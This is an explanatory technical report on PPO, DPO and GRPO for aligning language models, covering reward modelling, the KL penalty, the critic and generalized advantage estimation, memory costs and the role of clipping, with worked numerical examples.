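# PPO and simpler preference methods for aligning language models: when the value head and clipping pay off

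## What are PPO and DPO, and what are they for?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training to produce responses that people prefer or that pass a correctness test. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better, without the scoring step.

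PPO and DPO address a gap left by pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers call the work of closing the gap post-training, and it now takes up much of their computing power. The lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%.

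### The language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent looks at its situation, takes an action and sooner or later receives a reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The model itself is the policy, because for any text it gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response:

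π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Every method in this report changes π. The methods differ in which responses they make more or less likely, and by how much.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of them and usually comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors do the writing and labeling for InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. But demonstrations are slow to write, and training only on them gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one.

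### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one that a person preferred and one that the same person rejected. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data are quite noisy.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and a ranking does not supply one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

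P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%.

Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. They take a language model, typically the SFT model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and train it to reduce this loss on each pair:

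loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model already scores the preferred response two points above the other, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes little. If it scores the preferred response two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises that response's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

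A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest, the models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% when predicting the preferences of labelers in the training group. Even a perfect score would only show that the model had learned the preferences of the people it was tested on. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned InstructGPT to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

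Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the output, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one or by running code against tests. Developers call this a verifiable reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Verifiable rewards avoid the errors of a reward model, but they cover only tasks where such a check exists, which excludes tasks like writing a tactful letter.

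### The objective that the methods share

Whatever the source of the reward, PPO and DPO in their standard forms aim at the same target:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score when prompts x come from the training set and the policy π writes the responses y. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses the policy writes. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

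If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response loses 0.23 points of reward when β is 0.1, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. The change is still worthwhile if the response scores more than 0.23 points above the alternatives. With β at zero, training would maximize reward alone, and with a very large β, the policy would stay close to the reference model.

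The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. A policy that drifts far enough from that text will produce bad responses that score well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Standard gradient methods cannot maximize this objective directly because writing a response involves choosing discrete tokens, and that choice is not differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling responses and raising or lowering their probabilities according to their scores. Rafailov and colleagues used algebra to avoid it.

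### Three families of methods

PPO works in rounds. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts a KL penalty at each token. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come from each point in a response, and PPO measures each token against this prediction. PPO then updates the policy over several passes through the batch, with clipping to remove the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion. It then discards the responses, and the updated policy writes new ones.

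A PPO run uses four models, according to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic. The critic is itself a large language model that changes throughout training.

Critic-free reinforcement learning trains in rounds, as PPO does, but without a critic. The best-known example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It keeps PPO's clipping, though some older and simpler critic-free algorithms do not clip.

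Methods in the DPO family train on preference pairs, without rounds of sampling responses from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's probabilities in place of the reward, which leaves a single classification loss on the pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

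The families therefore also differ in where their training text comes from. Online methods train on new samples from the current or a recent policy, while offline methods train on a fixed dataset, which an earlier model or some other model may have written. PPO and GRPO are online by design. DPO is usually offline, but its loss doesn't require that. A developer can sample new pairs from the current policy, label them and continue training.

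| | PPO | Critic-free RL (such as GRPO) | DPO family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses | New samples from the policy | New samples, several per prompt | Preference pairs, usually a fixed set |
| Source of the signal | Reward model or verifiable reward | Reward model or verifiable reward | Which response in the pair won |
| Critic | Yes | No | No |
| Clipping | Yes | Yes in GRPO | No |
| Reference model | Yes, usually as a penalty in the reward | Yes in standard GRPO, as a penalty in the loss | Yes in DPO, inside the loss |
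| Models in memory, if a reward model gives the score | Four | Three | Two |

### Why "PPO against DPO" is hard to read

Suppose a model trained with PPO beats one trained with DPO by three points on some benchmark. The gain could come from the critic or the clipping, which DPO lacks, or from another difference in the table. For example, the PPO model learned from its own recent responses, while the DPO model learned from text that it may never have been likely to write.

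A PPO run may also have used more prompts than a DPO run. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model could score whatever the policy wrote. DPO needs a pair of responses to each prompt, with a human or automated label for which is better. PPO can use much more compute than DPO on the same data, because it samples responses throughout training and runs more models.

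*DeepSeekMath* describes each training method by its data source, its reward source, and the coefficient that determines how strongly each token's probability goes up or down. In its comparison of methods, DPO used responses from the SFT model and got its reward from a rule that checked answers. PPO used responses from the policy as it changed during training and got its reward from a trained reward model. The two methods also used different formulas for the coefficient. Because all three components differ, comparing the methods' scores can't show how much each component contributed to the result.

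Comparing two methods can be more informative when they differ in fewer ways. PPO and GRPO both train online and both clip. According to Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the basic difference between them is how they estimate the advantage (how much better an action turned out than expected) and whether they need a critic to do it. The original GRPO also moved the KL penalty out of the reward and drew 64 responses per question, so the two are not perfectly matched. Comparing offline DPO with online DPO is also useful, because they use the same loss and differ only in how fresh the samples are.

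### From 2017 to 2026

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games rather than on language. They wanted an algorithm that could safely take several training passes over each batch of experience and that needed only a few changes to existing code. The policy for their main robot experiments was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, tiny compared with any language model.

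In March 2022 InstructGPT made PPO the standard choice for language models. It used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then trained a reward model on comparisons, and finally ran PPO against that reward model with a KL penalty at each token. Practitioners call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI started the critic from the reward model's weights. It also mixed some pre-training updates into the PPO stage, because PPO alone had made the model worse at several public language benchmarks. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. These results show that the recipe worked and that PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning. They provide little evidence about the value of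 the critic or the clipping, because InstructGPT didn't test any other method of learning from the comparisons.

DPO followed in May 2023. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and reported that it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, and that it was much simpler to implement and tune. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, partly to save memory and compute, because a critic is typically about as large as the policy. DeepSeek also doubted that a critic could learn accurate values for every token when the reward model scores only the last one.

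In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that it trained with GRPO, and critic-free methods became especially popular for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek still used preference data to train the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage for reasoning, followed by a second one for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The Chinese company Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2, an open model for coding and other long tasks, on June 13, 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO, which has no critic. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, the team switched to PPO with a critic because the new model's tasks ran so long that it split each attempt into pieces, which it could not easily average across a group.

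## What does the value head add?

The critic that Z.ai brought back for GLM-5.2 is a network much like the policy, except that its output layer, the value head, produces a single number that predicts the reward still to come. This gives PPO an estimate of how well a response is going before it is finished. Reinforcement learning can run without this estimate, but PPO uses it to make training less noisy and to work out how much each token contributed to the result.

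### The plain policy gradient

Training should change the policy's parameters so that the expected reward J rises. For one prompt x, J is a sum over every response the policy could write:

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(y)

R(y) is the reward for response y. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of J (the direction in which J rises fastest) is Σ ∇π(y | x) · R(y). Nobody can add up a sum over all possible responses. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and this identity turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy samples:

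∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient splits into one term per token:

∇J = E[R(y) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

This is the policy gradient, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives in a more general form. Each ∇log π term is the direction that makes one token more likely at its position, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. A developer samples some responses, scores them, averages the reward-weighted gradients and updates the model.

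The weakness is that a single reward multiplies every term. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-token solution to a mathematics problem and gets the right answer, for a reward of 1. Training pushes up all 2,000 tokens equally, including a wrong turn at token 300 that the model only corrected at token 900. If another solution is sound until a slip in its last line and gets a reward of 0, its good steps get no credit. Over enough responses these errors average out, because wrong turns are more common in failures than in successes. But in a batch of a few hundred responses, much of the update can be noise, and the problem gets worse as responses get longer. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it.

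*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this variance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the squared size of one token's gradient term is at most C on average, the variance of the estimate from a single response of H tokens is at most C · H. The real variance could grow more slowly, but in simulated control tasks the researchers measured more noise relative to the signal at longer horizons. Averaging over B independent responses divides the variance by B, so responses ten times as long may need up to ten times as many samples for an equally reliable update. Each of those samples also takes more compute to generate.

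### Subtracting a baseline

A cheaper remedy is to subtract an expected reward b, the baseline, from the actual one. Training then multiplies each token's term by R(y) − b. This looks as if it should change what the model learns, but on average it changes nothing. At any point in a response, the average contribution of the baseline is

E[b · ∇log π(token)] = b · Σ π(token) · ∇log π(token) = b · Σ ∇π(token) = b · ∇1 = 0

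where the sums run over all possible next tokens. Their probabilities always add up to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The argument needs b to be the same whichever token the policy picks. It places no other restriction on b, which can depend on the prompt and on all the earlier tokens.

A small example shows the benefit. A policy chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, and increasing its single parameter makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A earns a reward of 11 and B a reward of 10. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an update of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and sampling B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, in favor of A, but each update is at least twenty times that size, and on average half of them point the wrong way. With a baseline of 10.5, sampling A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and sampling B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5)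 = 0.25. The average is the same, but the update no longer depends on which answer is sampled. Rewards like 10 and 11 can easily arise in practice, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary.

The simplest baselines are averages of past rewards. An average over several responses to the same prompt, which GRPO uses, also allows for the fact that some prompts are harder than others. But it is one number for the whole response. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when it starts, and a blunder at token 300 cuts that to 5%, then 50% is a poor estimate of what to expect from token 301 onward. The natural baseline at each point is the expected reward from that point, which reinforcement learning researchers call the value:

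V(sₜ) = E[reward still to come | sₜ]

Here sₜ is the prompt plus the response tokens before token t. The critic estimates V(sₜ), which is the probability that the policy succeeds from sₜ when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The proof also allows a critic to use information that the policy never sees, as long as that information doesn't make the policy's next token any easier to predict. In their mathematics experiments, Wei and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer and a worked solution.

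### How the critic learns

Developers usually build the critic by putting a value head on the SFT model or, where there is one, the reward model, according to Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*. The critic then trains alongside the policy on the same rollouts, to reduce a squared error:

critic loss = average over tokens of (V(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

Gₜ is the return, the total reward the response received from token t onward. In RLHF it includes the KL penalties, so the critic learns to predict the final score minus the penalties still to come. PPO implementations often also limit how much the critic's predictions can change in one round.

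When the only reward comes at the end, the return Gₜ is the same at every token. After a successful response, the critic's target is therefore 1 at every token, even in the middle of a mistaken step. The critic can still learn different values for different points, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average outcome. If three in ten continuations from some point succeed, a prediction of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.21, while a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.25. But the policy rarely writes the same long passage twice, so the critic usually gets only one outcome for each point and has to generalize from similar responses. The probabilities it has to predict also change as the policy improves.

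A value head can be a small addition to the policy, as its name suggests. In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues allowed the policy and critic to share a network with two output layers. Training then maximizes the policy's clipped objective, minus a constant times the critic loss, plus a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. But they used separate networks in their main robot experiments, and language-model developers typically do the same, which makes the critic a second full language model.

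### From values to advantages

With a critic in place, PPO can judge a token by what happened to the predicted reward when the policy wrote it. The one-step error is

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward rₜ arrives right after token t. For most tokens it is zero or, in RLHF, a small KL penalty. V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction before the token and V(sₜ₊₁) is its prediction after, with the value after the final token set to zero. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but developers normally set γ to 1 for language models because the response matters as a whole.

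If the critic were exact and the only reward came at the end, the one-step error for every token but the last would be the change in the probability of success. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TPPO* that this change is also the token's true advantage. They estimated such changes by sampling many continuations from different points in a model's responses. In one response, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, but then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution, which lowered its chance of getting the right answer by 0.992. In another, a correct step in a counting problem raised the chance by 0.430. Reinforcement learning researchers call finding such steps credit assignment, and a method that gives every token in a response the same advantage cannot do it within a single response.

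Real critics are not exact, so relying entirely on one-step errors is risky. The alternative is to wait for more of the real outcome. A two-step estimate compares V(sₜ) with the critic's prediction two tokens later, a three-step estimate with its prediction three tokens later, and the longest estimate uses no later prediction at all, only the actual reward minus V(sₜ). Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues set out in 2015, is a weighted average of all of them. The weights shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, with each extra step. After some algebra the average becomes a sum of one-step errors:

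Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the advantage is the one-step error. At λ = 1 with no discount, the intermediate predictions cancel out, so the advantage is the actual return minus V(sₜ) and the critic serves only as a baseline. Any λ below 1 involves bootstrapping, which uses the critic's later predictions in place of the actual final reward.

### A worked example

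For example, a four-token response might succeed and receive a final reward of 1, with γ = 1 and no KL penalty. If the critic's values before each token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, the one-step errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
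| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The critic's estimate of the chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after the second token, then recovered after the third.

At λ = 1 the second token gets an advantage of 0.4 because the response did better than the 0.6 that the critic predicted. Training therefore makes the token more likely, though it gets less credit than the tokens on either side of it.

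At λ = 0 the advantage is −0.3, so training makes the token less likely even though the response succeeded. This advantage comes only from the critic's two predictions, so the final reward does not directly affect it.

At λ = 0.5, the one-step estimate of −0.3 has weight 0.5, the two-step estimate of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 has weight 0.25, and the full estimate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 has the remaining weight of 0.25. The weighted estimates happen to sum to zero, so the token's advantage does not push its probability up or down.

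Which of these is right depends on the critic. If its values are correct, 30% of continuations after the second token succeed. At λ = 1, the token's advantage is then 0.4 in the 30% of rollouts that succeed, like the one in the table, and −0.6 in the rest. The average is −0.3, which is the advantage λ = 0 gives every time. With a correct critic, λ = 0 therefore removes the variation between rollouts without changing the average advantage.

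Suppose the critic is wrong about the third value, and 90% of continuations after the second token actually succeed. The second token was then a good one, with a true advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. At λ = 1, its estimated advantage is 0.4 nine times out of ten and −0.6 the other time, which averages to the correct 0.3. At λ = 0, the estimate is −0.3 every time, and more samples don't help unless the critic improves.

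This is a trade-off between variance and bias, and in the GAE paper Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous. Variance increases the number of samples training needs, but enough bias can make training converge to a poor policy, or not converge at all, however many samples it has. The researchers also note that lowering λ introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, while lowering γ does so even when the critic is perfect. In their experiments on simulated robots, the best λ was well below the best γ. This may not hold for language models, whose responses can be many thousands of tokens long. With λ fixed at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.6% for a token 100 tokens from the end, which is one reason some developers now adjust λ to the length of the response.

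The choice of λ also matters for failed responses. If the four-token response had ended with a reward of 0, the advantages at λ = 1 would be −0.5, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.8, so training would discourage every token. At λ = 0, the first three advantages would be the same as before and the last would be −0.8. The third token would still be credited for the rescue, and the fourth would be penalized for the failure. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) mainly criticizes critic-free methods for not making this distinction, since they give every token of a wrong answer the same negative advantage even when the early steps were correct.

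### How much is accurate credit worth?

Fine-grained credit could in principle be unnecessary, because the policy gradient is already correct on average and at λ = 1 a critic only reduces noise. *VinePPO* is a useful test because it changes only how PPO estimates values. Kazemnejad and colleagues removed the critic and instead sampled nine new continuations from the policy at each reasoning step. The step's value was the fraction of continuations that reached the right answer, and every token in the step got the same advantage. Reinforcement learning settings rarely allow restarting from the middle of an attempt, but a language model can do so because it only needs the partial text as input.

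They trained models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The sampled values gave higher test accuracy than standard PPO, GRPO and a variant of DPO, and the lead over PPO was larger on MATH. Every method trained on the same number of responses per question, and the extra continuations were used only to estimate values. Each update took up to five times as long as in PPO for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one, but both models matched PPO's best accuracy in less time overall. The small model needed a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, and the large model needed about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time. Using nine continuations also worked better than using three or one, as one would expect if the accuracy of the values matters.

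This is fairly good evidence that knowing which steps helped is very useful, at least for mathematics with models of this size. It is much weaker evidence for value heads, because the method that did best didn't have one. Although Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned PPO carefully, its critic identified the best of five possible next steps at close to chance for most of training. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a standard critic got the direction of changes in value right only about half the time. A value head can provide the same information as the nine continuations with a fraction of the sampling, but only if its predictions are good.

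### What the critic costs in memory

The memory required is easier to work out than the benefit. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the memory needed to train a model with Adam, the usual optimizer. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for its 16-bit value and 2 for its gradient. The optimizer adds 12 more: 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 4 each for two running averages. This total of 16 bytes per parameter is still a standard convention, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts it. A frozen model has no gradients or optimizer, so it needs only the 2 bytes for each 16-bit value.

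A trained model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB and a frozen one takes 14 GB. PPO trains the policy and the critic, and it only runs the reward and reference models. If all four are the same size, the totals are:

| | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 GB | 112 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB | 252 GB |
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 112 GB | none | 14 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
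| DPO | 112 GB | none | none | 14 GB | 126 GB |

Nearly all of the memory gap between PPO and DPO comes from the critic. Dropping it saves 112 GB, and moving from critic-free reinforcement learning to DPO saves another 14 GB. The critic also takes computing time, because it has to make predictions and be trained. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe it as doubling the computation in the training stage, although generating the responses usually takes longer than training on them.

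These totals leave out the memory for sampling and for activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it trains. Both can be large. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB by the 16-byte rule and about 60 GB more for activations, or about 8 GB more if the system recomputes most of them when needed. The totals therefore understate PPO's memory use more than offline DPO's, because PPO trains a second model and samples throughout training, while offline DPO does not sample. The totals are also for all devices combined. ZeRO can split them across devices, so 252 GB over eight GPUs comes to about 32 GB each.

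With verifiable rewards, a program that checks answers replaces the reward model. This reduces memory use to 238 GB for PPO and 126 GB for critic-free reinforcement learning, the same as DPO. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models also switch off the KL penalty. Without it they don't need the reference model either, and the totals fall to 224 GB with the critic and 112 GB without it, so the critic accounts for half of PPO's memory.

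A smaller critic saves much more memory. One with 0.6 billion parameters takes about 10 GB, which would cut the four-model total from 252 GB to about 150 GB. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried a critic of that size with an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy improved, but less than with a full-size critic. Two small critics worked better, provided each trained on different responses to the same prompts. With two 1.7-billion-parameter critics, a 14-billion-parameter policy achieved better results than with standard PPO, and peak memory fell by 20%. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, such a pair would take about 54 GB, for a total of about 194 GB.

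*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the 16 bytes per trained parameter to 7 by storing the optimizer's numbers in compressed form, with no loss of model quality in the paper's tests. At that rate the critic adds 49 GB instead of 112 GB, and PPO with all four models fits in the 126 GB that DPO takes with the standard optimizer.

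## What does clipping add?

Clipping uses almost no extra memory because it changes the policy's loss rather than adding another network. The critic helps PPO determine which tokens to make more likely, while clipping limits how much PPO changes token probabilities based on one batch of responses.

### Why reusing a batch needs a ratio

The policy gradient is an average over responses that the current policy generates. Generating them is slow, so developers try to make several updates from each batch, by going through it more than once or splitting it into parts. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes 16 updates per batch. After the first update, the current policy is no longer the one that generated the responses, which is called π_old.

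Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each sample a weight. If f is any quantity that depends on the next token, then

E_π[f] = Σ π(token) · f(token) = Σ π_old(token) · [π(token) / π_old(token)] · f(token) = E_π_old[r · f]

The weight r = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability ratio. If a token had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy and has 0.15 under the current one, the batch contains it only two thirds as often as new samples would, and a weight of 1.5 corrects for this.

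With the weight r = π / π_old, training can maximize the average of r · A, where A is the token's advantage. The gradient of r · A is r · A · ∇log π, because ∇r = ∇π / π_old = r · ∇log π.

The correction covers only the choice of one token. The text before that token and the continuation after it still come from the old policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response, but that product can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the response gets a weight of about 21,000. PPO therefore uses the single-token ratio, which is a good approximation only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

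The objective r · A does not keep the policy close to the one that sampled the response. When a token's advantage A is positive, increasing its probability ratio r always increases the objective, so repeated updates would keep raising the token's probability based on a single response.

### The clipped objective

PPO's answer is to maximize the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

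The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases show what the formula does:

| Advantage | Ratio | r · A | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 (clipped) | None: the gradient is zero |
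| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 (unclipped) | Training raises its probability |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 (unclipped) | Training lowers its probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 (clipped) | None: the gradient is zero |

The gradient is zero when the clipped term is the smaller one, because small changes to the policy don't affect that term. This happens only when the token's probability has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favors. In the first row, a good token is already 50% more likely than when the old policy sampled it, so PPO stops raising its probability. In the second row, a good token has become less likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates to other tokens, and PPO still raises its probability.

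The formula has a weakness in cases like the third row, where the gradient has a weight of 1.5, because it sets no upper limit on that weight. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 would get 50 times the weight of one with a ratio of 1.

On the first update after sampling, the policy has not changed yet, so every ratio is exactly 1. No ratio is near a clipping limit, and the gradient r · A · ∇log π equals A · ∇log π, the plain policy gradient. Clipping can only matter from the second update on. With one update per batch, removing clipping would change nothing, provided that the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities.

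Clipping also doesn't strictly limit how far a token's probability can move. It removes the incentive to move the probability further but doesn't pull it back. One large update can carry a ratio from 1.1 to 1.6 before clipping has any effect, and the probability of a token with zero gradient can keep changing because all tokens share the same parameters. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, makes the same point and cites earlier work in which PPO failed to keep the ratio within its range. The range also resets with each new batch, so a token that becomes 1.2 times as likely in each of ten rounds ends up about six times as likely. The KL penalty is meant to limit this longer drift by comparing the policy with the fixed reference model.

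### Early evidence: vital for robots, idle in chatbots

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, mostly because the unclipped policy ended up far worse than random on one task. Penalizing the KL divergence from the old policy instead of clipping gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74. These tasks required some limit on policy changes, and clipping at ε = 0.2 worked best of the limits tested.

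Clipping made little difference in early preference training. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When they turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic, the reward curves hardly changed. The reward rose slightly when they also removed the probability ratio and set λ to 1, which turns PPO into a plain policy gradient with a critic as the baseline. Across all their models and datasets, PPO had been clipping less than 5% of the time on average.

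Their explanation is that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning have already concentrated a language model's probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, whereas a robot controller starts reinforcement learning with random parameters. The language model's policy therefore changes slowly, and old samples remain nearly as good as new ones.

This is good evidence for the setting it came from, but the responses there were short. On the dialogue dataset, the PPO-trained Llama model's responses averaged about 16 tokens. Reasoning models and agents now write thousands of tokens for each reward, and their training systems are much less tidy.

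### Stale samples and mismatched software

In a simple training loop, sampling and training alternate, so many processors are idle when some responses take far longer than others. To reduce this idle time, asynchronous systems sample and train at the same time. The policy may then go through several updates before a long response is finished. In Hou and colleagues' system, different versions of the policy can generate different parts of one response.

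Even when the parameters are identical, there is a second source of error. Developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two can round numbers differently and so assign different probabilities to the same token. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that the two programs' probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and that this stopped the reward from rising. Computing the output layer at higher precision raised the correlation to about 0.99 and allowed the reward to rise.

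Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, are especially sensitive. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single update to a 30-billion-parameter model changed about 10% of the subnetworks it used for the same response. If samples are stale or the sampling and training software don't match, the ratio of the training policy's probability to the sampler's can be far from 1 on the first update.

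Long responses make such errors more dangerous. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy:

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

ξ is the largest possible reward, T is the maximum number of tokens, and D is the largest change in the next-token distribution at any point. Going from 500 tokens to 5,000 makes the last term about 100 times as large for the same D. This is a worst case, and real errors may grow more slowly, but it explains why a drift that is harmless in a short chat reply might not be in a long proof.

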